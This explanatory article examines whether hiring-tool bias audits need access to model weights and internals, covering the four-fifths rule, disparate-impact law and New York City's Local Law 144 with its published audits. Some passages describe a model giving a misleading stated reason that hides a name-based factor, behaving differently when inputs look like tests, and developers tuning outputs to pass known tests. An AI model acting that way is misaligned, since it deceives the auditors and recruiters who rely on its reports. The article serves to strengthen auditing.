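# Whether regulated hiring audits should require access to model internals

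## Hiring tools, bias audits and levels of access

Many employers use software to sort job applications before a person reads them. The software may score each résumé against the job description, write a short summary of the candidate for a recruiter, or reject applicants who give a particular answer to a question. A bias audit checks whether such a tool disadvantages people of a particular race, sex or other protected group. Some laws require these audits. The best-known requirement, New York City's, covers only the tool's results, measured as the share of each group that it advanced or scored highly. An auditor can calculate those figures without knowing how the tool works.

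A growing number of hiring tools run on a general-purpose model, such as a large language model, that was trained for many tasks. Often neither the tool's vendor nor the employer has access to the model's inner workings. People disagree about whether the law should give auditors this access, and much of the disagreement is about practical questions, such as what each company holds and what an auditor could do with it.

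### From the job posting to the model

One screening decision can involve at least three companies: the employer, the vendor that sells the hiring tool, and the model developer that trained the underlying model.

Suppose someone applies for a job as a bookkeeper through an applicant tracking system (ATS), the software an employer uses to receive and manage applications. The employer wrote the posting, perhaps starting from a draft by the software, and chose the screening questions. The vendor HiringThing explains in *How does our applicant tracking system (ATS) use AI?* that an employer can include "knock-out questions" and decide which answers trigger a rejection notice. If the applicant gives the wrong answer about a certificate, the application may be rejected before any language model has processed it.

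Otherwise the vendor's software extracts the name, past jobs, dates and schools from the résumé. How much of this it passes on matters a good deal for an audit. RChilli, which sells résumé-reading software, offers language-model processing as an option. Its customers may ask which provider and model it uses, whether the provider receives the whole résumé or only some fields, and whether it keeps the prompts and outputs. If the model never receives the applicant's name, the name cannot affect its output, but other details that suggest the same things about the applicant, such as a women's college or a sports club, still may.

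The vendor then combines the résumé, the job criteria and instructions on what to assess into a prompt, the written input to a language model. The model usually belongs to another company. Lever states in its *Talent Fit AI Brief* that it uses external, closed-source language models, maintains none of its own and does no training on hiring outcomes. Pinpoint, another vendor, sends applicants' data to OpenAI's models through an API, which lets one company's software query another's. Pinpoint says that OpenAI neither stores the data nor trains on it.

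Some tools compare texts numerically instead of putting a question to a language model in this way. The one described in ADP's *Profile Relevance FAQ* (2026) calculates how closely the experience, role history and skills on a résumé match the job description. It uses several models, including JobBERT-v3 and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. Both are embedding models, which convert a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists, so the software can measure how far apart a résumé and a posting are. Anyone can download JobBERT-v3 along with its weights, the numbers that a network learns in training and that determine its behaviour, whereas OpenAI keeps its model's weights private and sells only the output.

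Some vendors use a developer's models through a cloud company. Lever uses Bedrock, a service on which Amazon hosts models from several developers. HireVue, which sells interview and assessment software, lists an Amazon-hosted service of this kind in an archived privacy policy. According to HireVue, the model providers there have no access to customers' data, prompts, logs or completions (the model's replies). Under that arrangement, the developer has the model's weights but no record of the applicants.

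The model's output goes back to the vendor, whose software shows it to a recruiter as a score, a rating or a summary. ADP intends its ratings to be one of many factors in an employer's choice, and Pinpoint says that recruiters and hiring managers make every final decision. An auditor therefore has to decide whether to measure the tool's scores, the recruiter's choices or both, because the two may show quite different gaps between groups.

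### Selection rates and the four-fifths rule

In a bias audit, a group's selection rate is the share of its members that the tool advances, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the highest group's rate. In an example from *Auditing the Audits*, by Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the impact ratio for women is 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, New York's formula replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scored above the median.

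The number 0.8 is the threshold in the four-fifths rule, which comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), which enforces US law on workplace discrimination, adopted the guidelines jointly with three other federal bodies. Enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, but not a ratio above it. The rule's wording does not cover a ratio of exactly four-fifths, as in the example. Had 39 women advanced, the ratio would have been 0.78, which agencies would generally have regarded as evidence of adverse impact.

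The guidelines allow exceptions to the four-fifths rule. A smaller gap can still amount to adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small. If employers select 50 of 100 people in one group and 40 of 100 in another, chance could easily produce the gap. A standard test for comparing two proportions gives a z-score of about 1.4, below the conventional threshold of 1.96. With 1,000 people in each group and the same selection rates, the impact ratio is still 0.8, but the z-score is about 4.5 and chance is no longer a believable explanation. Gerchick and colleagues point out that the rule is not the legal standard for discrimination, and that the EEOC itself has described it as "merely a rule of thumb".

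### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two main ways for an employer to discriminate. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected trait. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 lists race, color, religion, sex and national origin. Disparate impact means using, without adequate justification, a practice that is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group.

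The Supreme Court established the disparate-impact theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high-school education or a pass on a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately disqualified Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the Court held that good intentions did not make the requirements lawful. Congress wrote the theory into Title VII in 1991, and a case now has three steps. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer may then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

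Two hiring tools can each advance 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women for different reasons. One marks down résumés with employment gaps, which more of the women have, and this raises a question of disparate impact. The other marks down résumés with women's first names. This looks much more like disparate treatment, although a rule about acting "because of" sex is hard to apply to a model whose makers may never have wanted the effect. The impact ratio is 0.8 in both cases, so an auditor cannot use it to distinguish the tools. The auditor can distinguish them with a paired test, which means submitting two applications that differ only in the name and comparing the decisions. Language models may answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next, so the auditor has to repeat the comparison many times.

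The difference between the theories has become more important in the past year. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), advised the EEOC that its guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects alone. The office reads disparate-impact law as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It also argued that the threat of liability pushes employers to adjust results by race, which is itself disparate treatment.

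The EEOC plans to withdraw the guidelines. *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the agency's projected schedule as a final rule in November 2026, effective January 2027. *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* (Law360) reported that a rescission had gone to the White House for review. Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the statute, and the National Law Review stresses that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims. But if courts adopt the Office of Legal Counsel's view, a low impact ratio will be weaker evidence than it used to be, and evidence of what inside a tool produced the gap will matter more.

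### What an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) sorts audits by what the auditor can see. The levels below follow the paper's, with plainer names and one changed boundary.

In an output-only audit, also called a black-box audit, the auditor sees only a tool's inputs and outputs. These are enough to calculate selection rates and impact ratios. An auditor who can also submit made-up applications can run paired tests.

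Partial access also gives an auditor some of the numbers behind a decision, such as a raw score, the probability the model assigned to each possible answer, or an embedding. The auditor can use these to detect effects too small to change the outcome. If a different name lowers a score from 74 to 71 and the cut-off is 70, both applications advance and an output-only test shows no difference. But an applicant who starts at 72 would lose the interview if their score dropped by the same amount.

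Internal ("white-box") access covers the model's weights, activations and gradients. Activations are the numbers that a neural network computes at each layer as it processes an input. Gradients measure how the output would shift if an input or a weight changed slightly. An auditor with this access can look for activations that track an applicant's sex, alter them and see whether the decision changes. The auditor can also search efficiently for inputs that make the model fail, or train the model a little further to bring out dormant behaviour. Casper and colleagues place some activations under partial ("grey-box") access, but here all activations count as internal. They also describe an arrangement in which the auditor cannot copy the model's weights but can run any computation on the model, which permits every other technique they list for full internal access.

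Records access, which Casper and colleagues call "outside-the-box" access, covers training data, code, prompts, thresholds, logs and internal test results, but not the model's weights. With it, an auditor can read the vendor's instructions to the model, find a filter that removes applications before the model scores them, or check that the version being tested is the one in use.

Access to a model's internals does not necessarily include what the other levels provide. Someone who has a model's weights but not the vendor's prompt does not know what the model was instructed to assess. Different companies also hold different parts of the system, roughly as follows.

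| What the auditor wants | Who usually holds it | Level of access |
|---|---|---|
| Applications and the tool's decisions | Employer and vendor | Output-only |
| Scores and embeddings | Vendor | Partial |
| Probabilities of each possible answer | Model developer or cloud host, which may pass them to the vendor | Partial |
| Screening questions and cut-offs | Employer or vendor, depending on the product | Records |
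| Prompts, the tool's code, logs of its use | Vendor, sometimes also the host or model developer | Records |
| The general-purpose model's training data and internal test results | Model developer | Records |
| Weights, activations, gradients | Model developer, or a host that runs the model | Internal |

An employer that wanted to cooperate fully with an auditor could hand over only a few of these rows.

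### Factors that stay hidden

A suppressed decision factor is an attribute that changes a tool's decisions but is missing from its stated reasons or from the audit's reported results. Stated reasons are the explanation or written reasoning that a language model gives with its decision. The attribute might be sex or race, or a proxy such as a postcode. It can be suppressed without anyone hiding it on purpose. It can stay hidden in three ways, and each calls for a different remedy.

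The tool may leave the factor out of its stated reasons. For example, a model might mark the bookkeeper down because of a foreign-sounding name but give a lack of payroll experience as the reason. A recruiter reading that explanation would find nothing wrong with it. Asking for a fuller explanation would not help much, and Casper and colleagues warn that methods for explaining a decision from outputs alone are often unreliable. It is better to test the decision itself by changing the name and keeping the payroll experience the same. An output-only audit can do this if the auditor thinks of the right attribute to change.

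Paired tests cannot detect a factor that is inactive during testing. The test résumés may lack whatever triggers it, or the model may behave differently when an input looks like a test. Casper and colleagues note that developers who know what the tests contain can also change a model's outputs on those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. In these situations, the auditor needs tests that the vendor and developer cannot anticipate, or logs from real use. If neither is available, an auditor with internal access can look for the mechanism while it is inactive.

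Pooling results across jobs can hide disparities within each job. Suppose an employer uses one tool to fill two jobs, and 100 men and 100 women apply for each. The tool advances 60 men and 40 women for the first job, and 40 men and 60 women for the second. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.67, well below four-fifths. When the results are pooled, the tool has advanced 100 of 200 men and 100 of 200 women, a ratio of 1.0. Gerchick and colleagues name opaque aggregation of data as one of the weaknesses of New York's audits. The federal guidelines allow a similar problem across the stages of a hiring process, because the agencies will not usually expect an employer to examine each component if the process as a whole shows no adverse impact. The remedy is to report results separately for each job and stage, which requires detailed records from the employer or vendor but no access to the model.

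## The arguments for and against requiring internal access

The case for internal access rests on decision factors that stay out of sight however finely an employer breaks down the results.

The main legal articles in this debate date from 2017 to 2019, before vendors built résumé screening on large language models. The business objections come from a 2023 dispute about applicant data. Both sets of arguments need some adapting before they apply to a vendor that rents its model from another company.

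### What an auditor misses without the model

Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need both internal access and records access. Their first argument is that a tool accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could submit, so an auditor has to guess which ones to try. Suppose that one résumé in a thousand contains whatever triggers a hidden factor. An auditor who submits 1,000 résumés at random has a 37% chance of missing the trigger entirely (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times), and would need to submit about 3,000 to reduce that chance to 5%. If the trigger appears in one résumé in a million, the auditor would need about three million. To detect the factor, the auditor also has to compare a résumé that contains the trigger with a version that lacks it.

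Querying a system can show that it has a fault but cannot show that it has none. The result also depends on which queries the auditor chooses, and Casper and colleagues warn that a system can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination and still have biases in its underlying reasoning. An auditor who sees only outputs cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it.

Gradients reduce the guesswork, though they help more with images than with text because pixels can be changed by tiny amounts and words cannot. Researchers address this by using gradients to choose promising word substitutions, or by altering the activations, which do vary continuously. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which image models that were more robust to altered activations were also more robust to altered inputs. If the same holds for language models, an auditor who found that no modest change to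 the activations produced a biased score would have some evidence that untested résumés would not produce one either.

Activations can help an auditor check for flattery, such as a model tailoring its answers to a user's politics. If no classifier can tell from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model probably lacks the information it would need to tailor its answers. An auditor could run the same test for an applicant's sex, but a large language model that reads a name or a pronoun will almost certainly represent the applicant's sex in its activations. Detecting that information is much weaker evidence about the model's behavior than failing to detect it, since a model can represent a fact without using it.

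Fine-tuning, or training a finished model a little further, tests whether a developer has removed a behaviour or only hidden it. Casper and colleagues point to studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid almost all of a language model's safety measures. Those studies were not about hiring, but a bias that a developer had trained a model to hide might return in the same way when a vendor customised the model.

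A separate argument is that auditors should see records of how a model was trained and tested. An auditor who knows that an unrepresentative group produced the training examples has some idea of which biases to look for, and one with the developer's internal test results can concentrate on what the developer didn't test.

Most of the technical evidence here comes from image classifiers, planted triggers and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. A hiring auditor's job is easier in one respect, because the law provides a short list of attributes to check. Paired tests can measure the effect of each attribute directly, and findings about activations would not be better evidence that the effect exists. The argument for relying on paired tests is weaker for proxies and combinations that the auditor did not think to vary, such as a career break that counts against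 mothers but not fathers.

The paper's conclusions are also more limited than its title might suggest. Casper and colleagues consider access to internals and records necessary for a rigorous audit but not sufficient, and in 2024 they described the methods for interpreting activations as imperfect. They recommend more access where people want more scrutiny, but do not say how much scrutiny a hiring tool should get. They also want auditors to disclose what access they had, because a weak audit can do harm by leading people to trust a system more than they should.

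### Reading code and running it

Google argued the opposite in 2021 while lobbying on the EU's AI Act. According to Casper and colleagues, who call the claim unsubstantiated, the company said there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than "direct access to source code", such as input/output auditing. Google did, however, have some academic support on source code.

*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey et al., 2017) argues that disclosing source code is often neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. Even experts miss things when they read code. Heartbleed, a security flaw that put most internet users at risk, went unnoticed in public code for two years. Machine-learning code is even less informative, because it contains the training method and not the resulting decision rule. Publishing a rule can also help people game it, and can expose private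 data or trade secrets. An applicant who read the published rule would still not know whether the company had applied it.

Kroll and colleagues also criticise output-only audits, calling black-box evaluation the least powerful of the available methods. An auditor who sees different outcomes for similar inputs learns very little about why. The programmer may have written a special case, the inputs may naturally fall into different categories, or the rule may be too sensitive to small changes. In a blog post about the work, *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), they acknowledged that black-box testing on a broad set of inputs can help reveal some kinds of discrimination.

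Kroll and colleagues propose building accountability into a system from the start. One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment. Before applications open, a vendor could run its prompt, code and cut-offs through a function that produces a short string of characters, then publish the string. Nobody can work out the prompt from the string. If a rejected applicant later sues, the vendor gives the court the original files and a key, and the court can check that they match the published string. The vendor can therefore keep its files secret from competitors but cannot substitute a fairer prompt after the complaint. Further cryptographic proofs can show that particular decisions followed those rules. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this establishes that a company applied its rules consistently, but not that the rules were good.

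The objection to reading code applies less strongly to weights. Nobody can work out a large model's behaviour by reading its weights either, but an auditor who has them can run the model on chosen inputs while observing and altering its activations. This is much closer to the white-box testing that Kroll and colleagues prefer. Their article is a better argument against making companies publish code than against giving an auditor confidential access to a model.

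### Auditing the outcomes

Kim, a law professor, replied the same year in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that no design technique can guarantee fair results, because the causes of bias often lie outside the code. Kim describes a hiring algorithm that rates women as poor prospects. The employer may have measured physical strength when the job needs dexterity, or relied on ratings by prejudiced supervisors. Or women may really have performed worse there because they faced sexual harassment. An auditor who inspected the model might find only that it predicted its target accurately.

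Kroll and colleagues suggested hiring some low-scoring candidates at random to see whether the predictions were wrong. Kim answers that this will not remove the bias if its source remains, and may reinforce it. For instance, prejudiced supervisors would rate the new hires too. Someone therefore has to look at actual outcomes.

Outcome audits are of limited use if employers cannot legally act on the findings, and Kroll and colleagues doubted that the law would always let them. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for discarding the results of a promotion exam under which virtually all the promotions would have gone to white firefighters. Kim reads the case narrowly because the firefighters had spent months preparing for an announced exam, whereas job applicants have no legitimate expectation that a company will never change its algorithm. On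 this reading, an employer that discovers a disparity may revise the tool for future applicants. In *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), which Kim cites, an appeals court let Buffalo adopt a new promotion exam even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results. The Office of Legal Counsel's 2026 opinion, which treats adjusting results by race as disparate treatment, may still make employers nervous about revising their tools.

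Some groups also put outcomes first when New York was drafting rules for its audit law. Their letters are in the city's *Comments Received by the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* (2023). Data & Society, a research institute, wrote that what matters is measuring bias, and that exactly how a system is built is "largely irrelevant" to whether it may be biased. It cited journalists who had tested a personality-profiling tool for video interviews and found that the results changed significantly when candidates put on glasses or a headscarf, or added a bookshelf to the background. An auditor can discover such effects from outputs alone.

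Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, pointed out weaknesses in the draft rules' arithmetic that an auditor could fix without seeing the model. One was the median cut-off for scoring tools, since employers often want only the top few candidates. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0. But if the top 20 scorers are 15 men and 5 women, the ratio among the people most likely to get interviews is 0.33. Credo AI proposed reporting the ratio at the 50th, 75th, 90th and 95th percentiles. It also noted that a tool and the people who use it could each have a ratio of 0.81, which passes the four-fifths rule, while the whole process has a ratio of 0.81 × 0.81, or about 0.66.

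Better figures would still not explain why a gap exists, and Kim concedes that auditing alone cannot identify precisely when and how discrimination occurred. In Kim's example, an employer notices that its tool screens out minority applicants for call-centre jobs, re-examines the process, finds that some data inputs are unjustifiably biasing the results, and makes a change. That re-examination requires records that an employer renting its tool may not have. A tool can also discriminate without producing a gap. If it marked down women's names but gave extra credit for a qualification that more women held, it could have an impact ratio of 1.0.

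### Choosing the data and the target

Several of Kim's examples stem from choices that people made before there was a model to inspect. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) bases its case on those choices. It distinguishes the "screener", an algorithm that scores applicants, from the "trainer", an algorithm that produces the screener from records of past workers. People decide what the trainer should predict, which facts about applicants it may consider and which past workers to include. The trainer then produces the screener more or less mechanically.

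Each decision can introduce discrimination. A police force that chooses arrests as the outcome to predict will favour recruits who are likely to make arrests over those who are good at building rapport with the community. An employer may collect rankings of four-year colleges, which white students attend at higher rates, but not of two-year colleges, which Black students attend at higher rates. A malicious employer could hire the least productive minority applicants for a while so that the trainer learns from their poor records.

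An auditor who has the training data, the target and the list of inputs can work out where a gap came from. The auditor can rerun the training, and if the new screener is much more accurate than the company's, the company either built its screener badly or rigged it. The auditor can also change one fact about an applicant and see how the decision changes, which nobody can meaningfully do with a human recruiter. Kleinberg and colleagues agree that reading code will not reveal what an algorithm does, but think that these methods make up for it. They want the law to make companies store all the components, including the training data, for examination and experiment. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become even harder to detect.

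They analysed only one kind of machine learning, and their analysis may not fit a tool built on a general-purpose model. Lever, for instance, does not train on hiring outcomes, and nobody gave its language models a target such as being a good bookkeeper. A model developer trains on an enormous amount of text for many purposes, and an auditor could not realistically repeat that training to examine the results. The closest equivalents to the target are the employer's criteria and the vendor's prompt, and an auditor can get both through records access. For these tools, the argument favours asking for the prompt before the weights. But a model may also have learned associations between names and jobs from its training text, and neither the prompt nor the vendor's other records would explain those.

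### Secrets, privacy and cost

Employers' and vendors' groups objected in the same set of letters to the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, though their dispute was over access to applicant data. The draft rules required auditors to use historical data (records of a tool's real use) where there was enough of it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce replied that several companies might hold the data, which could make it impossible to compile and share. It added that sharing the data would raise privacy concerns and that a vendor's competitors could use it to build their own tools. The Chamber wanted test data to be the default for audits that vendors commission. It also complained about the cost of outside auditors and the lack of universal standards for their work.

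ADP asked for permission to use its own staff as auditors if they had not helped develop the tool, arguing that they would understand the system best. It welcomed a provision that let many employers rely on one audit of a shared tool, which would spare small and medium-sized businesses much duplicated work. The Institute for Workplace Equality, an employers' association, was fairly happy with the revised rules. It mainly wanted to know how much data was enough, and whether an auditor could use simulated data when no real data was available.

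On the other side, the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil rights group, wanted each audit to cover all of the employer's own data since the last one. It would have let auditors add other employers' data only as needed and required them to report it separately. AHEAD, a coalition of local civil rights and community organisations, accused businesses of trying to make the law meaningless and asked them, "What are you so eager to hide?" The audit firm BABL AI wanted the number of applicants published for scoring tools as well, so that readers could judge how uncertain the ratios were. BABL AI and Sanford Heisler Sharp, a law firm that represents workers, also objected that the rules would cover too few tools. The dispute was about results. None of these groups asked for code or weights, and the business groups did not argue against handing them over.

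The business objections would be stronger against access to weights. A general-purpose model is worth far more to its developer than a file of old applications is to a vendor, and the developer cannot take back a leaked copy. Casper and colleagues accept that leaks could expose trade secrets and allow misuse, but they reply that auditors can work remotely or on the developer's premises without taking a copy, under confidentiality rules like those for financial auditors. They think that auditors working under these precautions need not pose more risk than the developer's own employees.

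The privacy objection applies mainly to logs and historical results, and hardly at all to weights. To calculate impact ratios, an auditor needs to know real applicants' race and sex, which the Chamber says many employers and vendors do not collect. The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit, added that people may be uncomfortable disclosing a disability, their sexual orientation or their religious practices. An auditor who runs invented résumés through a model needs none of this information, whether they look at the outputs or the activations.

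None of these letters includes a cost estimate. ADP's point about shared audits could even support internal access, since one examination of a general-purpose model might serve every vendor that uses it. But vendors write different prompts, and a model that treats applicants evenly under one prompt may not do so under another.

### What evidence could settle

Part of the disagreement is legal, and turns on whether unequal effects alone should make an employer liable. Much of the rest is factual.

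The case for requiring internal access depends partly on how much good output tests miss in hiring tools. Queries miss some things in general, but this matters little here if paired tests catch nearly every factor that affects applicants. Researchers can measure what output tests miss by planting a trait in a model and seeing which auditors find it.

The case for requiring internal access also depends on whether internal methods give the right answers. An auditor who finds a representation of sex in a model's activations needs to know whether altering it changes the scores, and whether the effect matches that of changing the name on the résumé. If the two effects often differ, internal access will produce false alarms as well as discoveries.

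The case for requiring internal access also depends on where disparities come from. If most of them arise from employers' criteria and vendors' prompts and filters, an auditor can find them in the records and will learn little more from the model's weights. If they come from the general-purpose model, its developer has the best evidence but may have no contract with the employer and no record of the applicants.

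The cost of access is also uncertain. It depends on how long an internal audit takes, how many vendors can share one, and whether an auditor can do the work without being able to copy the model.

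## New York City's bias audit law

Local Law 144 of 2021 bars employers and employment agencies in New York City from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) calls New York the first jurisdiction anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

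The New York City Council's short bill, *Int. No. 1894-A*, sets out the basic duties. After two rounds of public comment, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, added the details in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). Enforcement began on 5 July 2023.

### Which tools the law covers

The law applies to an "automated employment decision tool", defined as a computational process, derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or artificial intelligence, that issues a "simplified output" such as a score, classification or recommendation. The output must also substantially assist or replace human discretion. Spreadsheets, calculators and junk-mail filters don't count.

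The rules give "substantially assist" a narrow meaning. The employer has to rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion that people or other evidence had reached. Suppose the bookkeeper's employer gives the software's score 40% of the weight, a work test 30% and the recruiter's opinion 30%. The law covers the software. If the employer swaps the weights of the score and the work test, the law no longer covers it, although the software and its scores are exactly the same. ADP's description of its ratings as one of many factors therefore doesn't settle whether an employer that uses them needs an audit. (ADP published audits in 2023 and 2024 anyway.)

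The rules are also hard to apply to some tools built on language models. They define machine learning and related techniques as those that generate a prediction or classification, and in which a computer at least partly identifies the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters in order to improve accuracy. A knock-out question written by a person would not meet this definition. A language model that scores résumés probably would, although nobody trained it to predict success in the job. A written summary of a candidate is harder to classify, though a recruiter may rely on it as heavily as on a score. The rules list scores, tags, recommendations and rankings as examples of simplified output, and they exclude software that merely translates or transcribes text.

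The law also does not cover the search for candidates. According to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), an FAQ from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, an employer can use software to scan a résumé bank or invite applications without an audit, because the people it considers have not yet applied for a specific job. The law applies only to jobs located at a New York City office at least part of the time and remote jobs attached to one.

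### What the auditor must be, and what the auditor gets

Auditors are not independent if they helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, if they work for the employer or vendor during the audit, or if they have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. These conditions rule out ADP's request to use its own staff. A vendor may still hire an outside auditor and let its customers rely on the result. The city keeps no list of approved auditors. The employer, not the vendor, is legally responsible for having the audit done.

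Neither the council's bill nor the rules' provisions on audits and data entitle the auditor to see a tool's code, prompts, training data or weights, or to test it with made-up applications. The closest provision to an access duty covers audits that combine several employers' data. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit only if it gave the auditor its own data. Gerchick and colleagues also found no access requirement in the law, and the published audits they read did not usually report what access the auditor had.

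An auditor could do every required calculation from a table with one row per applicant and columns for sex, race or ethnicity, and the tool's decision or score. Such an audit would be output-only in the narrowest sense, because the auditor would not run the tool.

The law allows audits to go beyond what it requires. The bill defines a bias audit as an "impartial evaluation" that must include a test for disparate impact but may include more, and the city describes its requirements as minimums. An auditor can run paired tests or read the vendor's prompt if the vendor agrees, but the law does not require the vendor to agree.

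### Fourteen groups and a median

The auditor calculates selection rates (or, for a scoring tool, the share of people scoring above the median) and impact ratios for men and women, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The categories come from a form that employers use to report the make-up of their workforces to the EEOC. The law does not require figures on age or disability.

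An example in the rules shows why combinations of sex and race or ethnicity matter. An employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and 50 of 92 men and 34 of 76 women score above the median, so the impact ratio for women is 0.82. Among Hispanic men, 12 of 16 score above the median. Among Asian women, 3 of 12 do, which gives a ratio of 0.33 relative to Hispanic men. This ratio is unstable because the groups are so small, and one more Asian woman scoring above the median would have raised it to 0.44.

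To limit noise of this kind, the rules let an auditor leave out the impact ratio of any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The auditor must justify the omission and still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate. In the rules' other example, a résumé screener assessed 2,571 people of known sex and race. Its only impact ratio below four-fifths is 0.789, for Native American women, of whom it selected 7 out of 17. Because they are 0.7% of the sample, the auditor could omit that ratio, and the published table would then contain no ratio below four-fifths. Readers could still calculate the omitted ratio from the published selection rates.

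### Historical data, test data and pooling

An audit must normally use historical data, meaning records of the tool's real use by one or more employers. An employer that has never used the tool can rely entirely on other employers' data, but one that has used it must contribute its own.

The rules set no minimum for that contribution. An employer could add 50 applications to a pool of 50,000 and rely on the combined result, which would reveal almost nothing about its own hiring. The employers in the pool also need not have used the tool for the same type of job, and pooling can conceal disparities within each job, as in the example of two jobs with offsetting gaps. Readers of the published summary often cannot tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted it.

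An employer may use test data only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The rules define test data as any data that is not historical data. The city has set no standard for statistical significance and no requirements for test data, saying it wanted to allow flexibility in a developing field. The summary must explain why the auditor used test data and where the data came from.

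If an employer doesn't ask applicants about their race or sex, the auditor may not guess these traits from names or addresses, because the city bars imputed and inferred demographic data. Under the city's guidance, the employer may use test data if its historical data is insufficient. A company that collects less information about its applicants can therefore get a less demanding audit.

### Publication without a pass mark

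Before using a tool, the employer must post the date of the tool's latest audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants of unknown race or sex, and each group's size, rate and impact ratio. It must also post the date it began using the tool. The employer must keep this information in the employment section of its website, or behind a clearly labelled link there, until at least six months after it last uses the tool.

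Employers must give candidates at least ten business days' notice that they will use the tool, and must tell them which job qualifications and characteristics it will assess. A general notice on the employer's website is enough. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process or an accommodation, but under the rules the employer does not have to provide an alternative, so an applicant who objects to the software may be unable to apply without it.

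Local Law 144 sets no pass mark for audits and requires no specific action in response to their results. An employer whose audit shows a ratio of 0.33 can publish the figure and keep using the tool without breaching the law. Other discrimination laws still apply, including the city's own, which a different agency, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces.

### What 116 audits reported

Gerchick and colleagues began looking for published audits as soon as the law took effect. The city keeps no public collection of them, so a team of six spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months searching employers', vendors' and auditors' websites. By early November 2024 they had 44 reports containing 116 audits, where an audit means the results for one tool and one job position. Eleven audit firms had produced them. The researchers found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry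 report found that more than 98% of those companies use applicant tracking software. (Not all such software falls under the law.)

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. One low ratio can easily be due to chance, because a complete audit contains up to 23 group figures, some for very small groups. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race or by race and sex combined, none from sex alone. In 41% of the sets of results that included a low ratio, a non-White group had a rate less than four-fifths of a White group's.

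The audits' arithmetic was also inconsistent. Under the rules' formula, no ratio should exceed 1.0, yet 54% of the audits contained a ratio that did. Most of these came from DCI Consulting Group's audits of HireVue's tools. DCI's method of combining results sometimes compared groups against a group other than the most-selected one. Gerchick and colleagues also noticed identical results in different employers' reports. Audits of HireVue tools at JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to draw on some of the same analyses.

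About three-quarters of the reports used historical data and 16% used test data. The researchers could not tell which kind the rest had used. In some audits, the applicants' test scores had no connection to the tool and came from a standard random-number function in Python. If an auditor draws random scores in the same way for every group, about half of each large group will score above the median, and the impact ratios will be close to 1.0 whether or not the tool is fair. Another set of test data produced exactly the same selection rate for every group.

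Readers could easily miss these problems. One audit that relied entirely on test data presented its results on a red, yellow and green dashboard, and every result was green. Another auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most applicants' race or sex was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that firm had failed a tool.

### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants, and in several, these applicants far outnumbered the rest. The law requires a count of them but excludes them from the impact ratios.

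Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose an audit identifies *n* applicants from a group, of whom the tool advanced *s*, and there are *x* more applicants whose group nobody knows. The group's selection rate is lowest if all *x* belong to it and the tool rejected every one of them. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and the tool advanced them all. So

*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

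If 40 of a group's 100 known applicants advanced and 50 more are unknown, the group's rate lies between 0.27 (40 ÷ 150) and 0.60 (90 ÷ 150). If the top group's rate is 0.5, the audit reports an impact ratio of 0.8, but the real ratio could be anywhere from 0.53 to 1.2. A ratio above 1.0 would mean that this group had the highest rate.

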